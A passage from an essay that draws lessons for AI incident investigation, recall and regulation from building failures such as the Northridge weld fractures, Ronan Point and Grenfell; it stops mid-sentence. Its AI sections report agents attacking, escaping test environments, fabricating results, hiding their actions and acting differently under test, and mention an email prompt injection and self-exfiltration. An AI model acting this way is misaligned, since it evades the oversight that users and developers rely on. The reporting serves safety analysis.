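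Accident investigators also study the people involved. In aviation, many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, the supervision, and the organisation's decisions. Wijk and colleagues mainly cover the agents' actions and the conditions they worked under. OpenAI also describes the training, lists the missed warnings, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

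NIST also learned little about how the mistakes at Surfside had gone unnoticed, but in that case the records were missing after forty years. The investigators arrived at OpenAI only weeks after the events, but the agreement did not allow them to ask about the company's response.

### The case for routine investigations

METR had proposed fuller investigations in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

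The August investigation was of the narrower kind. The investigators obtained nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model, and its training was off limits.

Critics objected that these terms were far weaker than a crash investigator's. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and decides for itself what to examine and publish. Manufacturers take part in its fact-finding because investigators need their expertise, but the board writes the findings. A company that sets the questions, edits the answers and decides whether to invite the same people again has influence over an investigation, even if it acts in good faith.

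OpenAI was not obliged to give outsiders access, and Platformer notes that the company did not have to publish this much detail either. Others who asked for evidence got less. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI in August asking for the logs and complained in September that the company had not released them.

OpenAI did bring the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, and twice invited them back to fill gaps in their data. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent. A formal inquiry might have taken much longer to see any transcripts, especially if lawyers had fought over each request, but it would have had a stronger claim to the ones it needed.

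METR's later work with Anthropic, another AI company, suggests how much outside reviewers depend on a company's goodwill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and they expect different terms in future. METR could publish its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. An incident inquiry would face the same problem with trade secrets, though neither of these reviews investigated an incident.

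Legislation could deal with some of this. Common Dreams quotes a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a law that would protect certain confidential information and have a single agency investigate, with priority over others. The 2002 act that governs NIST's work on collapses has similar provisions. Investigators would then see confidential information without having to publish it, but the public would have to take some of their reasoning on trust.

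Legal powers to investigate are only useful if there is still evidence that investigators can read. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) warned OpenAI that steps it was taking could make such investigations harder in future. The August findings on motive depended almost entirely on chains of thought that people and other models could understand. Without them, investigators would know what the agents had done but would have to guess why.

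### Incident databases

Few incidents will get an investigation of this size. For the others, the public record consists mostly of databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm from AI systems. METR (2026) has a smaller public collection of incidents involving agents. It rates each one by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by what it did to avoid detection.

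METR had documented 44 such incidents by May 2026, with access to internal models and unpublished information from four companies. In some, agents escaped from test environments, and in others they invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anyone who read the collection in June would have known that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack already existed. A collection like this also gives investigators a list of possible causes to consider, similar to the list of about two dozen scenarios that the engineers at Surfside started with.

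Databases are much weaker on causes. A failure may come from the model's training, from something in its surroundings, or from a mistake in its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. These can look the same from the outside. In 2025, for example, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal a user's private information. Someone who saw only the result might blame the model's training or judgement, while someone who read the log would see that it had followed instructions in an email. Databases that rely on public reports seldom have the log, the chain of thought or a description of the agent's tools. An entry on the Hugging Face attack written from July's press coverage would probably have given the wrong main motive.

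Published reports of AI failures cannot show how common a failure is, because they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. OpenAI went about a week without noticing an attack by hundreds of its own agents, so smaller incidents could easily go unrecorded. CROSS, the confidential reporting scheme for structural engineers, has the same weakness, but an AI version could collect details that companies will not publish. It would be useful to investigators only if companies kept the agent's log, the model version and a list of the tools the agent could use, and handed these over on request.

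## Finding everything else that shares the flaw

Once investigators know why one structure failed, somebody has to work out which others could fail for the same reason. The search is urgent when many structures have the same flaw, because a single earthquake can hit them all.

On 17 January 1994, the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles cracked the joints of welded steel frames, which most Californian engineers considered the safest structures they knew how to design. Hundreds of buildings had the same joint, and the model code of the time gave engineers good reason to use it.

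### The connection that cracked

Some buildings resist sideways pushes with solid walls or diagonal braces. A moment frame has neither. Its beams and columns meet in rigid joints, so the building can sway only if the steel itself bends. (*Moment* is the engineers' word for a turning force.)

A steel beam looks like a capital I when seen from the end. The horizontal plates at the top and bottom are its flanges, and the upright plate between them is its web. In the usual Californian connection, a welder fused the ends of both flanges to the face of the column, and bolts held the web to a small steel tab. When the building sways, the column pulls on one flange and pushes on the other, and then the forces reverse.

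Engineers expected the beams in such a frame to bend permanently near the columns during a severe earthquake and absorb the energy of the shaking. Steel that can bend this far without breaking is ductile. Because designers counted on ductility, codes let them give the frame only a fraction of the strength it would have needed to spring back undamaged. If a weld snaps before the beam bends, the frame loses the ductility that justified its low strength.

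*State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, a history by Reis and Bonowitz from 2000, gives many reasons why the welds snapped. Stress was highest where the beam met the column, which was also the weakest place. To weld the bottom flange, a welder often sat on top of the beam and worked downwards, stopping and restarting at the web, and defects collected there. A steel strip called a backing bar usually stayed under the finished joint and hid the root of the weld from inspectors. From the late 1960s, contractors adopted a faster welding process, and the wire they most often used had no specified resistance to cracking. Early frames had rigid connections at nearly every joint, but labour was expensive, so later designers used fewer of these connections and much larger beams, which put more strain on each weld.

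### How the code came to favour it

The main evidence for the connection came from tests that Egor Popov, of the University of California at Berkeley, and R. M. Stephen published in 1972. They bent full-size specimens back and forth until they failed. All of them reached a permanent bend of 0.02 to 0.06 radians, or roughly one to three and a half degrees. Four of the five specimens with bolted webs then broke abruptly. The researchers still described the connection's ductility as excellent, and it became the standard for steel moment frames in the western United States.

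Later results were no better. In 1985, researchers tested eight half-size joints for a 47-storey building in San Francisco, and six failed in a brittle way. The researchers still concluded that the tests had validated the design. The test beams were 18 inches deep, but the building's beams were to be 36 inches deep. No test programme before the Northridge earthquake used a beam deeper than 24 inches, and an analysis afterwards found that deeper beams bend less before they break.

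When a specimen broke early, researchers usually blamed the welding. They were often right, but bad welding was so common that they should have treated it as a property of the connection. Engineers interviewed for the SAC Steel Project's *Lessons from Inspection, Evaluation, Repair and Construction of Welded Steel Moment Frames* said that the profession had been too optimistic about the tests and tended to forget the poor results. Popov later said, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

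Meanwhile, changes to the building code had encouraged the connection's use. From 1961 the Uniform Building Code, a model code that California and other western states relied on, required any building taller than 160 feet to have a moment frame of steel, or of something tests had shown to be equivalent. Hamburger notes that no welded frame of the modern type had yet been through a strong earthquake. By the mid-1970s the connection with welded flanges and a bolted web was standard practice, partly because bolting the flanges cost about twice as much as welding them.

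The 1988 edition wrote this practice into the code. Engineers could treat the standard connection as strong enough to make the beam bend, but had to design any other connection for 125 percent of the beam's strength. Builders in Los Angeles County had already put up more structural steel in the 1980s than in the previous two decades combined, so the rule did not create the practice. It did give the connection official approval for both tested and untested beam sizes, and it made the alternatives less attractive.

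One clear warning was published a month before the earthquake, too late to be acted on. In December 1993, the researchers Engelhardt and Husain reported tests of eight connections with ordinary field-quality welds. They had hoped each would reach a permanent bend of 0.015 radians, but only one did, and they called for a review of the design. When they had raised the question of weld quality two years earlier, a prominent welding expert had replied that it was "very much out of line" to treat their specimens as typical.

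### Earthquakes that built false confidence

Steel frames got much of their reputation from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which they survived better than most buildings. But those frames had riveted joints, and the masonry between their columns provided much of their resistance. Engineers came to credit welded frames with the same record, although they were a different kind of structure.

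After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, inspectors studied thirty completed steel buildings and knew of no significant damage to their frames, which seemed to confirm that steel frames withstood earthquakes well. Most of the tall ones were in downtown Los Angeles, where the shaking was fairly mild, and one engineer warned at the time that the earthquake had been too far away to test them. Inspectors also didn't usually look at the joints, which were behind ceilings and fireproofing. They mostly recorded cracked plaster and lifts that had stopped working.

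Two 52-storey steel towers were still under construction, so their welds were easier to see. The number of cracks in the lower two storeys had risen by a quarter. The investigators thought small cracks were normal in such heavy welding, but they called the possibility that earthquakes were causing the cracks "disquieting". Experts still disagree about these towers because the framing on the affected floors was unusual.

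The Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 cracked connections in at least five steel buildings around San Francisco Bay. Owners eventually had about thirty buildings inspected, nearly all after Northridge had given them a reason to look. One six-storey building had shown little more than minor cracks in its finishes in 1989, but inspectors found 107 damaged connections in it seven years later. Workers found 28 cracked welds in another building, which was under construction when the earthquake struck. Most were reportedly by one welder, whom the contractor had already fired. The welder may have been at fault, but that explanation gave nobody a reason to check other buildings.

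According to Hamburger, engineers did not understand what the fractures of 1971 and 1989 meant, and news of them did not spread. Meanwhile, engineers grew more confident each time the frames looked undamaged after a moderate earthquake. These earthquakes were weak evidence because the shaking was seldom strong enough to test a frame, and when a weld did break, the building usually looked the same from outside.

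### Counting the damage

After the Northridge earthquake, an engineer opened a ceiling at the city hall of Santa Clarita, north of Los Angeles, and a broken bolt fell on his head. He removed some fireproofing and found cracks in the connections. Others found similar cracks in buildings that had seemed undamaged.

The government later paid the SAC Joint Venture, formed by three engineering organisations, to investigate the problem. Published counts of the damaged buildings differ by a factor of ten. The SAC Steel Project's *Project Description* puts the number with brittle fractures at over 200. Hamburger, one of the project's leaders, reports visible fractures in more than 20 buildings and suspicious ultrasonic readings in well over 100.

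Reis and Bonowitz, who also wrote for SAC, based their figures on a building-by-building comparison of the inspection records. They call the figure of 200 unsupported and think about 100 is probably correct. The higher counts seem to have arisen because some people mistook lists of buildings awaiting inspection for lists of damaged ones, and because inspectors counted small flaws that ultrasound had detected inside the welds. These flaws made up about two thirds of the damage first reported, but researchers now believe they date from construction. Hamburger's figure of 20 is harder to explain, but it probably comes from early inspections and includes only visible cracks.

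The best data cover 155 buildings in which inspectors had examined enough connections to judge. They found no broken connections in 65 and at least one in the other 90. In 37 of those 90, no more than a tenth of the inspected connections had broken, while in three, more than half had. Even the figure of 100 leaves out damage that nobody looked for, and inspectors did little work in downtown Los Angeles.

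Buildings that shared the flaw therefore did not all fail together. Two hospital buildings in Woodland Hills stood side by side and were built at the same time, but one had fractures in about a tenth of its connections and the other had none. The flaw made fractures much more likely in any building with the connection, but the soil, the direction of the shaking and the welder's skill also mattered. Height, age and damage to lifts or partitions did not predict which buildings had cracked, so the only way to find out was to open up the joints.

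### Searching one building at a time

Inspection typically cost $800 to $1,200 per connection, and two or three times as much if the fireproofing contained asbestos. An owner with 100 connections could spend $100,000 and find nothing wrong. Most repairs cost another $5,000 to $8,000 per connection, not counting lost rent. Many owners preferred not to know whether their buildings had a problem. Testing laboratories also told the SAC Steel Project of columns that somebody had marked "OK" in chalk after an earthquake, although nobody had removed the fireproofing over the joints.

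City officials decided they would have to compel inspections. Their first draft, in mid-1994, covered every welded steel frame in Los Angeles, about 1,000 buildings. To get it through the council, they cut it back to areas where inspectors had already found serious damage, which left about 300. Then they dropped the residential buildings. The council passed the ordinance unanimously in February 1995, a month after the earthquake in Kobe, Japan. The ordinance left out the downtown towers. Reis and Bonowitz suggest that downtown may have seemed undamaged in early 1994 because so few people had inspected buildings there. By May 1998, more than four years after the Northridge earthquake, the city's records showed about 230 inspected buildings.

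It was easier to keep the flawed connection out of new buildings. In September 1994 the International Conference of Building Officials, which published the Uniform Building Code, removed the standard connection from the code in an emergency change. Engineers then had to show by cyclic testing that their connections could bend far enough. At first this made new steel frames impractical, since few projects could wait for the tests or risk failing them.

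SAC then spent $12 million on field, laboratory and analytical research. *Overview of a Program for Reduction of Earthquake Hazards* (Mahin, Malley and colleagues, 2000) describes nearly 100 coordinated studies in the second phase, including more than 120 full-scale tests. The project's 2000 guidelines offered designs for eight tested connections. In one, the fabricator trims the beam's flanges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there rather than at the weld. The first formal standard followed in 2005. Hamburger (2014), in *AISC 358*, writes that engineers went from one type of connection to none, and would soon have ten. A flaw in any one of the ten should now affect fewer buildings.

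Existing frames benefited much less. The engineers SAC interviewed said few owners did more than restore broken joints to their earlier condition unless a government agency was paying. Outside the inspection zones, many buildings presumably still have the old connection.

The profession learned from what was in effect a near miss involving about 100 buildings. None of the welded frames collapsed, and Mahin and colleagues report no loss of life. This was partly due to good design. A connection with a broken bottom flange still has its top flange and its bolts, and some frames were several times stronger than the code required. Luck probably helped too, because relatively few of these buildings stood where the shaking was strongest. Reis and Bonowitz estimate that only four or five of the 155 would have counted as hazardous under the later guidelines, but they also note that some buildings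 were damaged by shaking weaker than their designers had planned for.

Following the code also did not protect buildings from damage. Mahin and colleagues believe that most of the damaged buildings met the codes and standards of their day, although inspectors found a great deal of bad welding. Better enforcement would have helped at Champlain Towers South. In Los Angeles, it would have improved the welds but also produced more connections with the same poor design.

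### Kobe, a year later

Exactly one year after Northridge, an earthquake in Kobe killed more than 5,000 people. The SAC Steel Project states that 10 percent of the city's steel buildings designed to current Japanese standards collapsed, but this figure is probably wrong. If it were right, modern steel frames would have failed far worse in Japan than in California.

In an appendix to the history by Reis and Bonowitz, Masayoshi Nakashima of Kyoto University describes what seems to be the underlying survey. Japanese engineers looked for damaged modern steel buildings and found 988, of which 90 (9 percent) had collapsed. The survey did not count undamaged buildings, so the share of all modern steel buildings that collapsed must have been lower. Nakashima adds that no building constructed by the most recent methods collapsed. A different survey covered about 630 buildings in an area of severe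 shaking, including undamaged ones. It found that 17 percent had collapsed or been severely damaged and a third were undamaged.

The fractures are more instructive than the collapses. Unlike builders in California, Japanese builders used hollow square columns, did much of the welding in workshops with a different process, and made every joint between beam and column rigid. Their beams often bent noticeably before breaking, which was an improvement on Los Angeles. But connections fractured in Kobe too, mostly at the bottom flange, as in California. The two industries used different materials and methods but ended up with a similar weakness, and both had believed that steel frames were nearly immune to earthquakes.

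### What different AI models have in common

Copies of one AI model have the same flaws, without even the variation that comes from different welders. It is less clear how far models from different companies share flaws. If they fail independently, a user can protect against one model's mistakes by asking another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

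Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would be misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right. On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average was 60 percent. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, chance would give about 13 percent, and the average was 42 percent.

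Some of this has an obvious cause. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, gave the same wrong answer more often, and each of these factors added about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face data. Two of Meta's models, one of which appears to be built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. More puzzlingly, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

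Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes. On Helm, it predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74 percent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a finer measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

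These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who misunderstand a question also tend to choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same error. Better models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors may come from trick questions and faulty keys. We also don't know how far results about exam questions apply to dangerous behaviour such as deceiving users or breaking out of a test. Both studies are from 2025, and the models they examined are now well behind the best.

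Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a second model provides an independent check. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges are biased towards models similar to themselves.

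In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 multiplied by itself twenty times). When each firm ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom one model underrates is also much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than they would be if the models' errors were independent.

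A rule could make AI systems more alike, as the 1988 code did for steel frames. If a law or an industry standard named one safety test or training method and made every alternative harder to justify, developers would sensibly adopt it. All their models would then share any flaw it failed to catch or prevent. The emergency change of 1994 suggests a way to limit this risk, because it required engineers to demonstrate a result but let them choose the connection. That approach still depends on good tests, and the tests of the 1970s and 1980s had used beams that were too small.

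### Recall and replacement

Looking for a known flaw in other AI models should be far easier than it was in Los Angeles, where inspectors had to remove fireproofing. A developer can run the same test on all of its models, outsiders can run it on any model they can use, and the thousandth test takes no more work than the first. The search will still miss flaws that appear only in unusual conditions, and flaws in models that behave differently when they detect a test.

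The remedy can also be faster, as long as the model runs only on its developer's own computers. The developer can then remove a fault from every copy with one decision, which makes a shared fault less alarming. OpenAI could deactivate its research model after the July attack, but no building official could have taken a thousand steel frames out of use the same way.

The advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and build new models from it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The Los Angeles officials were in a similar position, except that they had a rough list of the buildings and could order inspections. The close match between Meta's related models suggests that a model built from a flawed one may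 well inherit the flaw, and nobody has a complete list of the models built this way. Stolen weights present the same problem, and the people holding them have no wish to cooperate.

Some systems are hard to withdraw even though the developer controls them. If hospitals or power companies come to depend on a model, switching it off could do more harm than leaving a modest flaw in place. Companies would then want to delay, for much the same reasons as the owners who kept their ceilings closed. A fallback system would make the decision easier if it did not share the flaw, though an older model from the same developer might well share it.

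For replacement to work, the new version must also be better. In Los Angeles, early tests suggested that simple repairs might leave a joint no stronger than before. A developer that retrains a model with similar data and methods could likewise reproduce the fault, or hide it from the test that revealed it. If the replacement reaches every user in a day, so will any new flaws it has. Releasing it to a small group first would reduce that risk but leave everyone else using the flawed version for longer.

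A recall works only if someone orders it in time and the developer can still reach the system. The flawed steel frames stayed in place during the four years inspectors took to examine 230 of them. But if a developer is as slow to notice a problem as OpenAI was in July, a more capable misaligned AI might use the delay to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

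## Writing a rule after a failure and bringing it into force

Recalls and repairs deal with structures that already have a flaw. To keep the flaw out of new ones, somebody has to write a rule and somebody with authority has to bring it into force. Britain took both steps within two years of the Ronan Point collapse, and a detailed record of the arguments survives because members of Parliament debated in public.

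### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-storey tower of 110 flats in east London, the second of nine identical blocks. In *From Ronan Point to Grenfell*, a lecture by an English judge, Coulson (2023) explains that the local council wanted housing quickly and cheaply when skilled builders were scarce. It chose the Larsen-Nielsen system, a Danish method in which factories cast the walls, floors and stairs as concrete panels. On site, workers stood the wall panels on one floor, laid the next floor on top of them, and fixed the joints with bolts and mortar. The tower had no frame, so the weight on each wall could reach the ground only through the walls below it. The system's designers had intended it for buildings of only six storeys, according to *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (Pearson and Delatte, 2005).

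At about 5:45 a.m. on 16 May 1968, two months after the Ronan Point tower was completed, a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match to make tea. Gas had leaked through a broken brass nut behind the stove, and the explosion blew out the walls at the corner of the flat. According to UNC Charlotte's *The Ronan Point Apartment Tower Case*, those walls were the only support for the walls above them, so the corner of the 19th floor fell, followed by the corner of every floor above. The debris landed on the 18th floor, which gave way, and the collapse continued down to the ground. Nearly everyone was still in bed, and most of the bedrooms did not collapse. Four people died that morning, and one of the 17 injured died later.

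The explosion was fairly small. It did not damage the tenant's hearing, which suggests a pressure below 10 pounds per square inch, and investigators estimated that about 3 pounds per square inch had pushed out the outer wall. British fire brigades recorded 54 gas explosions that severely damaged homes between 1966 and 1968, according to figures in Hansard's *Buildings explosion hazard* (1970), so a tower with a gas supply in every flat needed to be able to survive one.

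A government inquiry under the barrister Hugh Griffiths found no evidence that the tower had broken the building regulations, and called this "manifestly an unsatisfactory state of affairs". The regulations required a building to carry its expected loads, but not to stay up if it lost a wall. In 1959, the committee in charge of the model byelaws had considered very tall buildings and decided that they needed no special rules. The government's Building Research Station had not followed up research from the Continent on progressive collapse in panel buildings. The inquiry also found that a strong wind or a fire could have started the same collapse. The designers had used a 1952 code and allowed for winds of 63 miles per hour, but a wind of 105 miles per hour was likely about once in sixty years at the tower's height.

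Some engineers disputed that Ronan Point's design was legal. One MP said in 1970 that the committee responsible for the code on precast concrete had formally concluded that the tower did not comply with it. But even a strict official would have found nothing in the regulations about progressive collapse. At Champlain Towers South, by contrast, the rules existed and the designers fell far short of them.

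In November 1968 the housing ministry told councils to check their existing panel blocks and strengthen the weak ones, and it paid 40 percent of the cost, later 50. At Ronan Point, builders replaced the fallen corner, fitted steel brackets between walls and floors, and took out the gas. The tenants moved back in. The architect Sam Webb kept warning that the joints were bad. When he tested some flats in the 1980s, a strip of paper pushed into the gap at the bottom of a wall came out at the ceiling of the flat below. In 1986, demolition workers took the tower apart floor by floor so that the joints could be examined. "Not a single joint was correct," Webb said, and some contained less than half the specified mortar. The discovery led to the demolition of the remaining Larsen-Nielsen towers.

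The 1968 repairs dealt with the flaw that the inquiry considered most important. The poor workmanship remained for another 18 years, although the inquiry had noticed some of it.

### Two ways to comply

The inquiry recommended that the building regulations require resistance to progressive collapse. The ministry responded with the Building (Fifth Amendment) Regulations 1970, which applied from 1 April that year to new buildings of five or more storeys, including basements. The Institution of Structural Engineers told its members that the regulations did not apply if the builder had already deposited plans with the council. Designers could comply in two ways and could combine both in one building.

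Under what might be called the removal route, the designer imagined taking away one piece of the structure at a time, regardless of whether an explosion, a lorry or a bad joint might remove it. A piece could be a length of beam or column between two supports, or a stretch of wall up to two and a quarter times its height. Any resulting failure had to be confined to the same storey and the storeys directly above and below. A designer could satisfy this requirement by showing that the failed area on each storey would not exceed 750 square feet or 15 percent of the floor, whichever was less. The limit was therefore 600 square feet on a storey of 4,000 square feet, and 750 on any storey larger than 5,000.

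Some pieces hold up so much that losing them would always cause more damage than this. For those, the designer had to use the pressure route. Each piece had to survive 5 pounds per square inch from any direction while also carrying the weight of the building, a reduced allowance for people and furniture, and any push that neighbouring parts would pass on to it under the same pressure.

Five pounds per square inch is 720 pounds per square foot. A wall 8 feet high and 10 feet long would have to withstand a sideways force of 57,600 pounds, or about 26 tonnes. Some later accounts misprint the figure as a force per inch or per metre, neither of which is a unit of pressure. The Scottish version of the rule, *The Building Standards (Scotland) Amendment No. 3 Regulations 1971*, gives the pressure as 34 kilonewtons per square metre, or 34 kilopascals.

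Ronan Point would have failed both tests. Its outer wall gave way at about 3 pounds per square inch, and the loss of that wall brought down a corner of the building from top to bottom.

### The argument over the figure

On the night of 9 March 1970, three weeks before the regulations took effect, the House of Commons debated a motion to annul them (Hansard, 1970). Austen Albu, the MP who doubted that Ronan Point had met the code, moved the motion on behalf of a group of engineers. Nicholas Ridley, a civil engineer, said the 5-pound figure had no basis in research, experience or theory and had been "plucked out of the air by the civil servants".

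Another MP, Graham Page, explained where the number came from. He said the ministry had needed one quickly in 1968 to decide which strengthening work to pay for, and had then used it in rules for all tall buildings without really considering how it would affect them. The engineers' professional body had already complained, in *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969), that the ministry had taken the inquiry's evidence on gas explosions "so literally".

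The critics also objected that the rule covered steel and concrete frames, which the inquiry had considered safe from progressive collapse, and that it gave designers no credit for vents that would let an explosion escape. Page thought the rule would create a false sense of security, because an explosion does not push evenly in all directions. Renée Short pointed out that a designer could follow the amendment and still produce an unsafe building. Albu put the cost at £18 million to £20 million and argued that the same money would save far more lives in the health service.

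The minister, Reginald Freeson, defended the figure as the only basis available. He said that research was under way and that the ministry could change the rule if a better figure emerged. His advisory committee had deliberately included framed buildings, because some of them could collapse progressively and the rest would already comply. His professional staff had looked at typical designs and expected little or no increase in cost if designers allowed for the rule from the start. Freeson suspected that Albu's cost figure came from strengthening old blocks, but admitted that nobody had been able to calculate the cost for new ones. Albu withdrew the motion.

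Ridley was exaggerating. The figure fell between the 3 pounds per square inch that had moved the wall and the 10 that would probably have injured the tenant's ears. But the critics were right that the figure rested on a single accident, and that nobody knew how strong gas explosions in flats usually were. If the ministry had waited for the research, builders would have kept putting up towers under regulations that ignored progressive collapse. The removal route also made the uncertainty less serious, because a designer who used it didn't need to know the pressure of an explosion.

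### What became of the rule

The engineers got part of what they wanted within a year. Their institution set up a working party, as *Building (Fifth Amendment) Regulations 1970* (1970) records, and in January 1971 it proposed a third method for steel and concrete frames. Designers would run continuous ties through every floor in two directions, each strong enough to resist a pull of 1,700 pounds per foot of width, so that the building would hold together better if it lost a column. The government accepted the idea and told councils it would be reasonable to ask for a relaxation of the amendment for such buildings. According to Hansard's *Building Regulations Advisory Committee*, the amendment stayed unchanged on the advice of the committee that had recommended it.

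A literature review for DCLG, the British department then responsible for building regulations, describes how the rule later changed. In 1985 the government replaced the amendment with one sentence, which required that an accident should not damage a building "to an extent disproportionate to the cause". The detailed methods moved into official guidance and the standards it cited. In 2004 the guidance extended the requirement to nearly all buildings except small houses and farm buildings, partly because engineers worried about long-span roofs on low buildings. It also introduced a systematic risk assessment for buildings taller than 15 storeys.

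The damage limits have changed a little. The 750 square feet became 70 square metres, and the Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) allows 100 square metres. The pressure hardly changed. In 2004 the guidance still gave 34 kilopascals for a "key element", meaning a part whose loss the building could not withstand. The figure that the minister had defended as provisional therefore remained in the guidance for at least 34 years.

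The DCLG review criticizes the pressure route for a different reason. A key element protects the building up to the design pressure, but a slightly stronger blast can cause a sudden, large collapse. The review calls this a "cliff edge" and recommends better guidance. Still, the rule was a considerable success, and Pearson and Delatte trace robustness provisions in many countries' codes directly to Ronan Point.

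### From recommendation to code after the World Trade Center

In Britain, one ministry wrote the rule and put it into force, but American investigators have to persuade many more people. NIST's investigation of the World Trade Center's destruction by terrorists in September 2001 ended with 30 recommendations. NIST announced that the International Code Council approved 23 code changes based on them in September 2008, for the 2009 editions of its model codes. The council approved another 17 in May 2010 for the 2012 editions, according to NIST (2010).

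Many of the changes deal with fire and escape. Buildings taller than 420 feet now need an extra exit staircase, and their sprayed fireproofing must stick to the steel about seven times as strongly as before. Tall buildings need glowing markings along the exit routes, lifts that firefighters can use, and radio coverage for rescuers.

NIST's first recommendation was that standards and codes across the country should prevent progressive collapse. In 2008 the council rejected nine proposals related to the investigation, including one on designing against progressive collapse. It did adopt a weaker rule, which requires a minimum of ties and continuous members in certain buildings over 75 feet tall. These are essential buildings, such as hospitals, and buildings whose failure would endanger a great many people, such as those with more than 5,000 occupants. NIST (2011) notes that this change is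 "not intended to prevent progressive collapse in structures". Britain had required new five-storey buildings to resist progressive collapse since 1970.

One possible reason for the rejection is that the design methods were still new. NIST had called for a standard method in the same recommendation, and had published its own guide to good practice only in 2007.

The lead investigator said in 2010 that the improvements were well integrated into American codes. Many were, but the total of 40 changes makes the response look more complete than it was, because some recommendations led to several changes each while others had no listed outcome by August 2011. One of the recommendations without a listed outcome would have made owners keep design documents for the life of a building, and some such documents were missing at Surfside.

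### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In July 2009, a faulty television started a fire on the ninth floor of Lakanal House, a 14-storey block in south London. Flames spread up the outside after reaching a cladding panel, and six people died. The coroner, Frances Kirkham, found that the panels did not have the required fire rating. She wrote to the responsible minister to recommend clear guidance on how fire spreads over outside walls, in language that ordinary builders could follow. She described the existing guidance as "a most difficult document to use". She also asked the government to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in existing towers.

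Coulson says that no action followed. Someone in government wrote that they had a duty to respond to the coroner, "not kiss her backside". A group of MPs wrote to ministers several times, asking for a review of the rules and warning of a major fire in a tower block. In October 2016 the housing minister confirmed that the government had publicly committed to reviewing the fire guidance, but the review had still not begun. Eight months later, fire spread over the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

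The warnings went back further than Lakanal House. English guidance accepted cladding with a rating called Class 0, which measured how flames spread over a surface but not whether the material underneath would burn. In 1999 a cladding fire at Garnock Court, in Scotland, killed a man, and a committee of MPs told ministers to drop Class 0. In 2001 government-commissioned researchers tested a Class 0 panel with a plastic core on a nine-metre wall. The panel failed within three minutes, and after six the flames reached 20 metres into the air. England kept the rating, while from 2005 Scotland required cladding on tall residential buildings to be non-combustible or to pass a full-scale fire test. After Grenfell, officials found potentially dangerous cladding on about 300 social housing towers in England and on none in Scotland. The comparison is not entirely fair because England has many more towers,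 but Scotland's zero is hard to explain without its rule change.

Part of the problem was political, because from 2010 the government required departments to remove one regulation for every new one, and in March 2016 it raised the target to three. Coulson also blames the reform of 1985, which replaced detailed rules with general objectives and handed some enforcement to private certifiers. His view counts against that of the engineers of 1970, who had wanted the law to state a general aim and leave the detail to codes of practice.

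The rule on progressive collapse went through the same reform and held up fairly well. Its guidance kept limits and loads that engineers could check and that were at least relevant to the danger. The fire guidance also contained a test, Class 0, but it measured the wrong thing. A general aim seems to work only when the detailed guidance beneath it is sound and somebody keeps it up to date.

Britain passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022, almost five years after the Grenfell fire. It created a new regulator and stricter duties for tall residential buildings. Coulson doubts that the Act goes far enough, because much of it assigns liability after a failure instead of setting clearer rules to prevent one.

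### Reporting laws for AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the 5-pound rule. The main new laws make companies publish their own safety plans and report certain incidents to the authorities. A reporting law can supply the evidence for later rules if its definition of an incident covers the events worth learning from.

California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

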